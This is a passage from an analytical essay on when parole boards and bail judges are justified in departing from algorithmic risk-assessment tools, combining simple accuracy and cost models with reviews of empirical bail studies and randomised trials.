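Some of the earliest evidence comes from parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board on a scale that gave prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors they had, such as having held a job. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with 16 or more points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

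Burgess then compared the scale with two prison psychiatrists' forecasts for about 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the scale. When they expected a violation, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the scale. The scale was barely more accurate than the better psychiatrist at predicting success and only tied at predicting violations, but neither psychiatrist matched it on both. The scale also produced a forecast for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

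The psychologist Paul Meehl collected comparisons like this in a 1954 book, and researchers have added many more since. Grove and colleagues (2000), whose figures Recht summarises, reviewed 136 of them. Formulas were clearly better in 46 per cent and people in fewer than 6 per cent, while the two performed about equally in the rest. The typical gap is modest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025), says that in the median study formulas are right 73 per cent of the time and clinicians 68 per cent.

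There are good explanations for the gap. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai list poor memory, fatigue, cognitive biases and racial prejudice among human weaknesses. They argue that officials should compare a tool with these flawed human processes, not with perfection. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein describes a more specific weakness found in bail research. Judges tend to treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the current charge is minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when the charge is serious. Reed's panel, which cited the violence of his robbery, may have made the second mistake.

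In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) conclude that preferring a human to an algorithm that generally does better "appears to be a serious mistake". They say in a footnote that they wrote "appears" because there may be a good reason to prefer the human judge in a particular case.

None of this proves that Reed's tool is better than Reed's panel. Nearly half of Grove's comparisons were close to ties, so Reed's lawyer needs figures from tests of this tool on prisoners like Reed. The lawyer also needs figures for the panel, but those may not exist, because a panel that writes "release denied" has not recorded a forecast that anyone could later check.

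### What departures do to accuracy

Suppose a panel has two options and one of them will turn out to be right. The tool recommends the right one with probability *a*. The panel departs in a share *q* of all cases, and the tool was wrong in a share *w* of those. When the tool was wrong, departing corrects a mistake, which adds *qw* to the share of right decisions. When the tool was right, departing creates a mistake, which takes away *q*(1 − *w*). The panel's accuracy is therefore

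*a* + *qw* − *q*(1 − *w*) = *a* + *q*(2*w* − 1).

Suppose a tool is right in 80 per cent of cases and a panel departs from it in 10 per cent. If the panel picks its departures at random, the share in which the tool was wrong, *w*, will be 20 per cent, and accuracy will fall to 74 per cent. If the panel is twice as good as chance at picking cases where the tool is wrong, *w* is 40 per cent and accuracy is 78 per cent. The panel matches the tool's accuracy when *w* reaches 50 per cent. A panel can therefore be much better than chance at spotting the tool's mistakes and still reduce accuracy by departing from it.

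The lawyer's first premise also implies that a person who is less accurate overall than a formula will be right in fewer than half of their disagreements, whatever the numbers. Suppose a clinician is right in 68 of 100 cases, a formula is right in 73 of the same cases, and they disagree about 25. The clinician must have been right in 10 of those 25 and the formula in 15, because their totals differ by five.

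But that is an average over all 25 disagreements, and the clinician may be right much more often in some of them than in others. Suppose that in five of them the clinician knew a specific fact that the formula left out, and was right in four. In the other 20 the clinician had only a feeling, and was right in six. If the clinician departs from the formula only in the first five, the two together get 73 + 4 − 1 = 76 cases right, more than either gets alone. So the tool can be more accurate than the panel, as the lawyer says, while some of the panel's departures still improve on it.

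An online experiment suggests that this can happen in practice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, asked people to make 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants, with help from different recommendation algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. People who used it did better than both unassisted people and the best algorithm alone. This result is unusual, though. In a review they cite of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and people assisted by algorithms on the same task, the assisted people did best in only 16.

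Departures also do less damage when the tool is weak. If a tool is right only 55 per cent of the time, random departures in a tenth of cases reduce accuracy by one percentage point instead of six. Some outcomes are very hard for anyone to predict. In a competition that Sunstein describes, 160 teams had detailed records of families from a child's birth to age nine and tried to predict the family's circumstances when the child was fifteen. For single events, such as whether the main carer had lost a job, the best methods were only slightly better than guessing. A panel would hardly be unreasonable to depart from such a tool, even if the tool were more accurate than the panel.

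### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far every mistake has counted the same, but a wrongful detention and a wrongful release may do different amounts of harm, *c*₁ and *c*₂, as in the earlier bail example.

If the tool recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, the judge avoids *c*₁ when the tool was wrong and incurs *c*₂ when it was right. Over many such departures, the judge gains when *w* × *c*₁ is greater than (1 − *w*) × *c*₂, which means when

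*w* > *c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

For a judge who detains someone against a recommendation to release, the two costs switch roles, so the threshold is *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

| A wrongful release costs | Releasing against "detain" pays if *w* is above | Detaining against "release" pays if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter as much as a wrongful detention | 20% | 80% |
| the same | 50% | 50% |
| four times as much | 80% | 20% |
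| ten times as much | 91% | 9% |

Judges who think a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention should therefore be very sure before they release someone against the tool's advice, but they can detain someone against it on a fairly small chance that it is wrong. Most of these detentions will be unnecessary. If *w* is 30 per cent, they make the judge less accurate than the tool but still reduce the total harm, so lower accuracy alone does not show that the departures were mistakes.

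Reed's score implies an 8 per cent chance of rearrest. If the panel accepts that figure and is concerned only with risk, refusing to release him makes sense only if a wrongful release is at least 11.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If it is four times as bad, the panel needs a reason to think his risk is above 20 per cent. His odds of rearrest would have to almost triple, from 8:92 to 20:80. A fact would raise them that much only if, among prisoners with his score, it was almost three times as common in those whom police later rearrested as in the rest. That is hard to believe about vague plans for work, but easier to believe about a plan to live with the man who helped him commit the robbery.

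The people who set a tool's recommendations may already have weighed these harms. If local officials wrote a table that recommends detention for anyone whose risk is above 20 per cent, they treated a wrongful release as four times as bad as a wrongful detention. A judge who detains someone "to be on the safe side" when the table recommends release is adding caution that the table already includes.

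### Broken legs

The best-known example of a good reason to depart from a formula comes from Meehl. An actuarial table gives a 90 per cent chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table, even if the table has been right far more often than they have.

A fact like this is an unusually good reason to depart from the table's prediction. The table left it out, it nearly determines the outcome, everyone understands why, and anyone can check it by looking at the cast. Bishop and Trout give an even plainer example in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*. A psychologist who had built a tool to predict reoffending among people convicted of child sexual abuse admitted to them that one should correct the tool if it gives a dead person any chance of reoffending.

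Adding a question about broken legs to the table would not solve the problem, because the list of rare events that might matter is endless. It seems that somebody should be there to notice them, but Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, and spoil more correct conclusions than they fix wrong ones. In the notation above, their *w* is below 50 per cent.

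*50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (Bishop and Trout, 2002) cites three studies, published between 1966 and 1984, in which experts who could override a formula predicted less well than the formula alone. In some experiments, the researchers had even told people beforehand that the formula was more reliable than experts. It usually made no difference whether the people overriding the formula were experts.

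### The case against selective defection

The philosophers Bishop and Trout call the habit of following a tool except when a case seems special "selective defection". They observe that people who do this will usually admit that the tool will be right more often in the long run, but deny that anyone should believe it this time. The philosopher Charles Peirce raised a similar puzzle in 1878. He asked how knowing that 99 of 100 cards are red bears on the next card, which will simply be red or not.

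The same thought often appeals to people who have met the person they are judging. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that any particular one has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, since his own life will determine what he does. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill had a good answer, which was that if every case were unique in that way, a doctor's past patients would be no guide to the next one either. Reed's panel can't dismiss the tool for relying on data about other prisoners, because the panel's own experience also comes from other prisoners, and fewer of them than the tool's data covers.

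Bishop and Trout argue mainly that a person who departs from a tool usually feels sure that this case is different, and that people are often wrong when they feel sure. They cite an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds on being right. People were right 73 per cent of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and only 85 to 90 per cent of the time when they gave odds of at least 10,000 to 1.

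Experience often can't correct this. Bishop and Trout imagine an old philosopher who is proud of his hiring because his junior colleagues are so good, but who has no idea how good the people he rejected would have been. Similarly, a parole panel hears about the prisoners it released who went on to commit crimes, but doesn't learn which of the prisoners it refused would have stayed out of trouble.

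They conclude that people should resist departing from the tool well beyond the point where resistance seems reasonable. They think departing is usually a bad idea without documented evidence that the special fact strongly predicts the outcome. A story about why the fact might matter isn't enough, because people invent such stories easily. For years, for example, psychologists blamed autism on rejection by the mother, with little more evidence than parents' memories.

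This argument is convincing against departures based on a feeling, but less so as a demand for documented evidence. Imagine that Reed told the panel he intended to find the shopkeeper and break his jaw again. There may be no study of prisoners with low scores who announce a plan like that, but the panel would be foolish to release him for that reason. His threat bears on his risk about as clearly as a broken leg bears on whether someone will go to the cinema. A better test would be whether the panel can verify the fact, whether the tool left it out, and whether its effect is plain without an elaborate story.

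Bishop and Trout do allow more departures by experts who have a well-tested theory of the outcome, as doctors do for some cancers. Such experts may depart successfully, especially when they rely on something the rule doesn't use. Bishop and Trout contrast this case with tools such as the VRAG, which estimates the risk of violent reoffending from twelve factors, including problems at primary school and separation from a parent before sixteen. These factors predict violence, but no confirmed theory explains why each one does. A panel using the VRAG therefore can't claim to understand the outcome well enough to see where the tool will fail, and parole panels are probably in this position most of the time.

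### Private information

Meehl's comparisons gave the clinician and the formula the same facts. Recht argues that the formula then wins almost by definition. Suppose 200 prisoners have identical files and 60 of them reoffend. Somebody who has only the files can't tell which 60. The best yes-or-no forecast is that none will reoffend, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and anyone who picks out a few as dangerous will do worse on average. To beat that rate, a person needs to know something that isn't in the files.

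Real panels often know things the algorithm doesn't. According to Sunstein, an algorithm does better than 90 per cent of judges on bail but worse than the top 10 per cent, apparently because the best judges have relevant information about the defendant that the algorithm lacks. His explanation fits research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that the better judges made more use of such private information and reacted less to striking events.

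An interview doesn't necessarily make a panel better informed. Employers and admissions officers who hold unstructured interviews predict less well than they would without them, according to Bishop and Trout. The interviewer forms a vivid impression and gives it too much weight. These findings concern hiring and university admissions, so they may not apply fully to parole, but Reed's twenty minutes with the panel do sound like an unstructured interview.

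An interview can produce either a fact or an impression. If Reed says that he will live with his accomplice, the panel has learned something it can write down and check. If he seems evasive, he may be nervous, tired, or hiding something. The research gives a reviewer some reason to be suspicious when a panel departs from the score because of his manner, but much less when it does so because of where he will live.

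### When conditions have changed

A tool that was accurate in the past may become less accurate as conditions change. Recht notes that software companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to keep them accurate, while some medical risk assessments stay the same for decades although they become unreliable within a few years. Coglianese and Lai, who are enthusiastic about algorithms, also make up-to-date data a condition of success. In *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a summary of their argument in The Regulatory Review, they add that officials need clearly defined goals and must check that a tool improves on what it replaces.

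A tool may still be the better choice in a setting where it hasn't been tested. Bishop and Trout consider someone who has to use the VRAG on violent offenders in India, where as far as they knew nobody had tested it. The tool would probably do worse there than in Canada, where researchers developed it. But nobody has tested a person's unaided judgement in the new setting either. If the tool has been more accurate than people in many similar places, it is probably still the better choice. For important decisions, Bishop and Trout would rather test both on the new cases first, if there is time.

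This reply works when people know only that things have changed, but less well when they know what changed. Suppose that last year the police in Reed's city stopped arresting people for possessing small amounts of drugs, and the tool's figures predate the change. Its rearrest rates are now too high, particularly for prisoners whose records mainly involve drugs. A panel that lowers its estimate for such a prisoner is making a correction that anyone can follow, and it should make the same correction for every similar prisoner until someone updates the tool.

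### Aims the tool does not measure

If Reed's panel accepted the forecast but thought nine years too short, and the law allowed it to consider that, the lawyer's second premise is false. The panel would still have its reason even if the tool predicted rearrest perfectly.

Lowens argues in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* that someone can reasonably choose a person over an algorithm that she knows predicts better than anyone, if she thinks the task involves more than prediction. He calls this a task mismatch. He also surveyed people about bail, describing an algorithm that predicted missed court dates far more accurately than judges and asking who should decide on release. Many of those who preferred judges were worried about a task mismatch, so their preference was not simply a failure to understand the figures.

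The mismatch reply is right about who should make the decision, but it doesn't justify replacing the tool's forecast with the panel's. If parole involves both risk and desert, the panel could take its risk estimate from the tool and judge for itself what Reed deserves. A panel that says "he is likely to reoffend" is making the same kind of forecast as the tool, and can't defend it by pointing out that parole is also about punishment.

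The forecast itself has a narrower mismatch, because it predicts any rearrest, which is not what most parole laws are concerned with. Suppose one prisoner has a 40 per cent chance of rearrest, nearly always for shoplifting, and a 1 per cent chance of committing serious violence. Another has an 8 per cent chance of rearrest, and half of that is for serious violence. A rearrest tool rates the first man as five times as risky, but a board whose job is to protect people from serious harm should be four times as worried about the second. The tool's accuracy in predicting rearrest therefore gives the board little help in deciding which of them to release.

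A panel that relies on this gap still needs some reason to think that Reed resembles the second man. It also has no obvious advantage in predicting serious violence, which is so rare that the panel has few chances to learn from its mistakes. The gap weakens the case that the tool is better at the legal question, but it doesn't show that the panel is good at it.

The other aims people cite against tools differ in which decisions they can support. Desert can support keeping a low-risk prisoner in prison or releasing a higher-risk one who has already served more than enough. Mercy supports only release, so a panel might free a dying man whatever his score, but it can't give mercy as a reason for refusing Reed.

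Being heard is a different kind of reason, because it supports holding a hearing but not reaching any particular result. The panel can hear Reed out and still follow the score, provided that something he said could have changed its mind. Some scholars doubt that a human hearing is always worth much to the person concerned. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Coglianese endorses fellow law professor Aziz Huq's view that a person may find it humiliating to have an official rapidly judge their flaws, and may prefer an impersonal machine. Huq argues that people have a claim to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Both accept that machines may do worse where a decision requires a fundamental choice of values, which seems to cover desert and mercy.

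### A bad policy and an unreasonable decision

Suppose researchers show that a parole board's departures are right 40 per cent of the time, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The board has a bad policy and would do better to follow the tool every time. But we can't tell from the average whether Reed's departure was among the 40 per cent that were right.

Most of the arguments for using the tool are about policies. Coglianese and Lai discuss whether a government should adopt a tool, and Bishop and Trout discuss the habits a good reasoner should have. *Conversable Economist* prefers an algorithm to an unknown judge for a loved one's bail hearing. That preference is sensible before the hearing, but it doesn't establish that the judge was wrong to depart from the algorithm's recommendation after hearing information the algorithm could not have had.

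A court reviewing only Reed's case can't find that the board has a bad policy, because *w* is a rate and Reed's file contains one decision. The faults that economists detect in judges appear only across many cases. Courthouse News' *Can Algorithms Help Judges Make Decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk that defendants pose. Even if that estimate is correct, it doesn't show whether a particular judge was wrong about a particular defendant.

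The court would also struggle to find that no reasonable panel could have refused Reed parole. Few parole laws specify how much risk is tolerable, and a panel can accept his score and still refuse him if it thinks a wrongful release is twelve times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

A reviewer can find from a single file that the panel had no reason to prefer its own forecast. Suppose Reed's panel wrote that it was refusing him only because of the risk of rearrest, that it had no doubts about the tool, and that he seemed more dangerous than his score indicated. By its own account, the panel based its decision only on the risk that the tool predicts, and nothing made the case an exception. If there is also good evidence that the tool is more accurate than panels like this one, the lawyer has all three premises. A court could then hold that the panel's reasoning has a serious gap, without deciding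 whether Reed is dangerous.

One could also ask the panel what rule it was following. A board could test "refuse low-scoring prisoners who plan to live with an accomplice" against its old files, and it could test "refuse low-scoring prisoners who make us uneasy" the same way. Meehl proposed the same kind of test for clinicians who insisted that they were surer than usual about a patient. He said that somebody should count how often they are right when they feel that way, and ignore them if they still do worse than the table. A court can ask a panel to state its rule, but only the board is likely to have enough files to test it.

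If the board tested its rule and the rule failed, Reed would have a stronger complaint, but it would be about the panel's method rather than its decision about him. Psyche's *What Should You Do When a Machine's Decision Does You Wrong* draws this distinction for people misjudged by an algorithm, who can claim either a correct decision in their own case or treatment by a well-calibrated instrument. The essay favours the second claim because individual appeals may add errors as well as remove them. The same reasoning could apply to a panel whose departures are known to be worse than the tool. Coglianese and Hefter, in *From Negative to Positive Algorithm Rights*, suggest that if AI tools bring proven improvements, people might eventually deserve a positive right to their use. Under such a right, Reed could object that the panel had used the worse method on him, even if nobody could show that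 its result was wrong.

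## What studies of departures have found

To judge a parole board's departures from its tool's recommendations, researchers have to count how many were right. They can do that when the board releases someone against the tool's advice, but not when it refuses to release someone against that advice, because nobody learns what that person would have done outside.

Most of the research concerns bail. The same problem arises there, but courts make thousands of quick decisions and the outcomes are known within months, so researchers have enough data to work around it.

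### The missing outcomes

Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants, and a judge releases 80 and detains 20. Of the 80, 12 miss court or commit a new offence. If 10 of the 20 detained would have done the same, the judge prevented 10 failures but also detained 10 people who would have done neither. If only 3 would have, the judge picked no better than chance and detained 17 people unnecessarily. The court's records would be the same in both cases because they show these outcomes only for defendants who were released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

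Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that assuming detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores ignores any information the judge had and the tool lacked. The assumption treats that information as useless, but a study of departures is meant to test whether it was useful.

Guessing at the missing outcomes doesn't help much either. In one American city, researchers first assumed that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released, and then that every one would have behaved badly. The share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on the assumption.

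A better solution uses the court's rota. If it assigns cases to judges more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. When a lenient judge releases 95 per cent of them, researchers can see how nearly the whole mix behaves, including people a stricter judge would have detained. Kleinberg and colleagues used this idea in a 2018 study, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, and found that judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. In their simulations, an algorithm could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7 per cent, or detention by up to 41.9 per cent. But they compared judges with an algorithm they had built themselves, so the study couldn't show what happens when judges see a recommendation and reject it.

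### Sixty-two judges and one tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who were shown a recommendation. They used 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had developed its own tool and tested it on local defendants. The tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of new crime from 1 to 6. It recommended detaining anyone with a 6 for new crime, about 16 per cent of the total.

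The judges departed from 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall. They usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes. By law they could consider only the risk of missed court dates and new offences, not what the defendant deserved, so the researchers could reasonably treat a high rate of misconduct as a sign of poor prediction.

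A judge may depart because he or she wants to release more or fewer people than the tool does, or because he or she disagrees about which people are risky. To isolate the disagreement about people, Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those people with the rate that would have followed from releasing the 80 per cent with the lowest scores:

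Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(tool, at the judge's release rate).

A positive Δ means the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the tool's would have. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does but is stricter has a Δ of zero, no matter how often they depart from its recommendations.

The tool's side of this comparison includes people whom judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate it. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a straight line through the 62 points, and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent for all defendants. They then did the same for only the defendants below each cutoff on the tool's scale.

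About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the tool. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 and 10 per cent in the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

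The 90 per cent figure is fairly precise, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The finding about random release is much less precise. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could easily be half.

The paper also notes that the city could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone, because 15.9 per cent of released defendants misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if all defendants had been released. That gap is only about one standard error. But releasing everyone would have increased total misconduct. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 defendants misbehaved, compared with nearly 15 if everyone had been released.

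Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend much less than arrests on where police patrol, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. These checks address the objection that arrests are a poor measure of who is dangerous. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue from COMPAS data that rearrest records magnify racial disparities rather than reflect actual risk. If so, a judge who allowed for this could be right but appear inaccurate.

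### What the better judges did differently

The better judges departed from the recommendations about as often as the worse ones, and for people with similar scores. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that estimate is imprecise and may be due to chance, since the researchers tested many characteristics of 62 people.

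The two groups mainly differed in how they used facts that the written report included but the tool did not. The worse judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more likely to release people with an aggravating factor, such as a pretrial officer's warning that the person had threatened somebody, even though those factors did predict misconduct.

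The worse judges also became less likely to release defendants after a hearing for someone arrested, while on bail, for murder or another very serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Across all the judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. The earlier case gave the judges almost no information about later defendants, and the misconduct rate among the people they released hardly changed.

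In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race. Their decisions fit these answers, as they relied less on money bail and more on supervision and on conditions such as drug treatment.

That last difference complicates the finding, because the study doesn't fully separate the effects of whom the judge released from the effects of the conditions the judge set. It compares the judge's release decisions with those the tool would have made. If treatment and supervision help people stay out of trouble, some of the better judges may have been good at choosing conditions rather than at predicting misconduct. Their results would still be better than the tool's, but a reviewer couldn't conclude that they had spotted its mistakes.

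### When judges follow the tool more often

Most earlier studies found that judges largely ignored algorithmic tools. An analysis published by the American Constitution Society (2018) found that judges' decisions hardly changed in two states where tools recommended much less incarceration. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that criminal court judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool the state introduced in 2020.

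Judges can ignore a tool without disagreeing with it. Most judges surveyed for *Judging Risk* accepted that sentences for eligible offenders should take account of the risk of reoffending, but most also said they lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A judge who agrees that an offender is low risk may still choose prison if no treatment programme is available. Other judges dismissed the tool itself, including one who paid it little attention and likened it to consulting psychics.

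*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, compared outcomes for defendants whose judges differed in how often they followed the tool. When the tool recommended release, 15 per cent of judges followed it less than 40 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent followed it more than 70 per cent of the time. Judges who followed it at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it at a low rate, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups had the same rate of recidivism. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more.

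The comparison counts everyone assigned to a judge, including people the judge detained, so it largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes. It is valid only if the two groups of judges had similar defendants. If they did, the extra people released by the judges who followed the tool more often may have been as safe as the tool predicted. Or detention may have prevented some offences at first and led to others later, for example because people lost their jobs. Either explanation would be a reason to detain fewer people, but only the first would show that the tool's predictions about those people were correct.

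Anwar and colleagues found that judges often departed from the tool's recommendations because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. About half of the variation between judges was unrelated to anything the researchers knew about them. A defendant's chance of release therefore depended a good deal on which judge happened to be on duty.

### New York City and the second penalty

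*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023, the largest recent count. The city's tool gives each defendant up to 25 points for the likelihood of attending court. It recommended unconditional release for 88 per cent of defendants. How often judges agreed with its recommendations depended heavily on the charge.

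| Charge | Judges released when the tool recommended it | Judges released when the tool advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 83% | 25% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 11% |
| Violent felony | 30% | 4% |

The 83 per cent may overstate the tool's influence. Judges released 78 per cent of everyone charged with a misdemeanour, so a judge who never looked at the tool would have "followed" most of its recommendations to release. The gap between the two columns suggests that decisions track the tool, but judges who weighed the same facts themselves would also produce a gap. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether judges considered the tool. Their figures count decisions that differ from the recommendation, and some of the judges who made them may not have known there was a recommendation.

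Judges were less likely to follow a recommendation to release someone with previous warrants, recent convictions or no current address. The tool had already taken points off for criminal history and housing, so Goh and colleagues conclude that judges were giving these factors too much weight. New York's appeal courts try to prevent the same double counting in sex-offender cases.

The evidence for a second penalty is good but not conclusive. The tool recommends release for everyone with 19 points or more, whatever the charge. Among people whom judges released, 96 per cent of those with 25 points attended every court date, compared with 93 per cent of those with 23 or 24. The average for everyone recommended for release was 90 per cent, so the average for people with 19 to 22 points must have been lower. A judge who is more cautious with someone on 19 points because of an old warrant may therefore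 be responding to a real difference that the recommendation hides. But that can't explain why judges unconditionally released only 39 per cent of people who had the full 25 points and faced a violent felony charge.

The tool recommended release for almost the same share of Black, Hispanic and white people charged with violent felonies. Judges followed those recommendations for 26 per cent of Black people, 32 per cent of Hispanic people and 43 per cent of white people. Adjusting for differences in charges, criminal history, housing and other factors reduced the gap between Black and white people from 17 percentage points to 9. Much of the gap therefore arose because judges gave extra weight to facts that were more common among Black defendants. The remaining 9 points could reflect racial bias or something the data didn't record.

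Whether these departures were mistakes depends on which goals the judges were allowed to pursue. According to Goh and colleagues, New York judges must choose the conditions reasonably needed to bring the defendant back to court, and may not set bail because they think someone is dangerous. On that reading, the tool measures the only thing that matters. But the statute also requires judges to consider a long list of factors, and in 2022 the legislature extended three of them to all cases: violations of protection orders, a history of using or possessing guns, and whether the alleged offence caused serious harm. Some of these may be unrelated to whether a defendant returns to court.

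This matters most for gun charges, where judges followed only 11 per cent of recommendations to release. A judge who refused because guns are dangerous had an unlawful aim, but if the judge refused because the statute lists a history of guns, it is harder to call the refusal unlawful, even if such a history does little to predict whether the person will return to court. A legislature that wants judges to follow a tool that predicts court attendance shouldn't give them a list of factors that bear on other risks.

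### Randomised trials

The studies so far compare judges with one another. A randomised trial can show the effect of the tool itself by giving it to judges in some cases and withholding it in others.

Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. In half of the hearings, chosen at random, the judicial officer saw the PSA's scores and its recommendation for or against cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed the interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when the officer did not see it and in about 25 per cent when the officer did. Most of the departures were more lenient than the recommendation.

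The trial let the researchers compare mistakes without knowing how detained people would have behaved. Suppose there are 100 defendants in each half, and *H* of them would behave well if released. *H* is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves. Without the tool, a judge releases 70 people, of whom 56 behave well and 14 don't. That is 14 wrongful releases and *H* − 56 wrongful detentions, or *H* − 42 mistakes in all. With the tool, the judge releases 70 people, of whom 58 behave well and 12 don't, which makes *H* − 46 mistakes. The judge makes four fewer mistakes with the tool, whatever *H* is.

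In the real data, the PSA did not significantly change the number of mistakes. Following its recommendations every time would have produced more mistakes than the officers' own decisions for missed court dates and for violent offences, mainly because the PSA recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well without it.

The two studies tested different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that 90 per cent of judges do worse than their tool. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool to release as many people as each judge did, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood. In the half of cases that officers decided without the PSA, they imposed cash bail on 25 per cent of defendants, while the PSA recommended it for about 36 per cent. Part of the PSA's poor result may therefore come from the table that turned scores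 into recommendations, which local officials could change without changing the scores.

The scores may also have been weak. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarised the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. People with high scores for risk of missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The comparison isn't decisive because it leaves out anyone who spent the whole period in jail, and officers may have kept the high scorers who looked worst in jail. By contrast, the city that Angelova and colleagues studied had a tool developed and tested on its own defendants, and the tool's scores predicted misconduct well.

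In the final results, officers also shifted towards the PSA's advice, with no effect on crime. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new offences, release without cash bail fell from 58 to 45 per cent. Across all cases, 28 per cent of defendants committed a new offence when the officer had the PSA, compared with 27 per cent when the officer didn't. Griffin and colleagues suggest this may be because bail has little effect on behaviour. They estimate that it changed what only about 5 per cent of defendants did. If so, an officer's choice to follow the tool or not had little effect on crime, but it still mattered a great deal to defendants who couldn't pay bail.

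*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer trial in four Utah counties, covering 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files alone, with or without the PSA. These judges were much harsher than the tool. When it recommended release, they imposed cash bail about 80 per cent of the time if they hadn't seen its advice and about 72 per cent of the time if they had. In Dane County, by contrast, most departures favoured the defendant, so calling a decision an "override" doesn't show whether the judge was stricter or more lenient than the tool.

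In the raw figures from Utah, the harsh departures don't look random. Among people the tool would have released, and whose judges hadn't seen the PSA, 14 per cent of those given cash bail faced a new arrest within two years, compared with 9.8 per cent of those released without it. The judges may have noticed something the tool missed. But 86 per cent of the people given cash bail had no new arrest, and Imai and colleagues warn that such comparisons can't show what would have happened under the opposite decision.

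They also argue that a risk score is incomplete because it estimates what a person will do if released, but not whether bail would change that. Some people would offend with or without bail, some would offend in neither case, and bail would make matters worse for others. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant because cash bail would do no good has departed from the recommendation without disputing the forecast.

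### Fairness and other aims

In some places departures have made outcomes fairer. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Pennsylvania tool that screens reports of child neglect and would have sent more Black than white families for investigation. Call staff narrowed the gap by considering each family's whole situation and allowing for the tool's limits. The opposite happened in New York City. One difference is that New York's tool recommended release at almost equal rates, which left little gap for people to correct. The narrower gap in Pennsylvania doesn't prove that staff identified neglected children more accurately. Proving that would require knowing what happened in the families they didn't investigate.

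Angelova and colleagues found that about a third of the bail judges they studied produced smaller racial disparities than the tool did among defendants equally likely to misbehave. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

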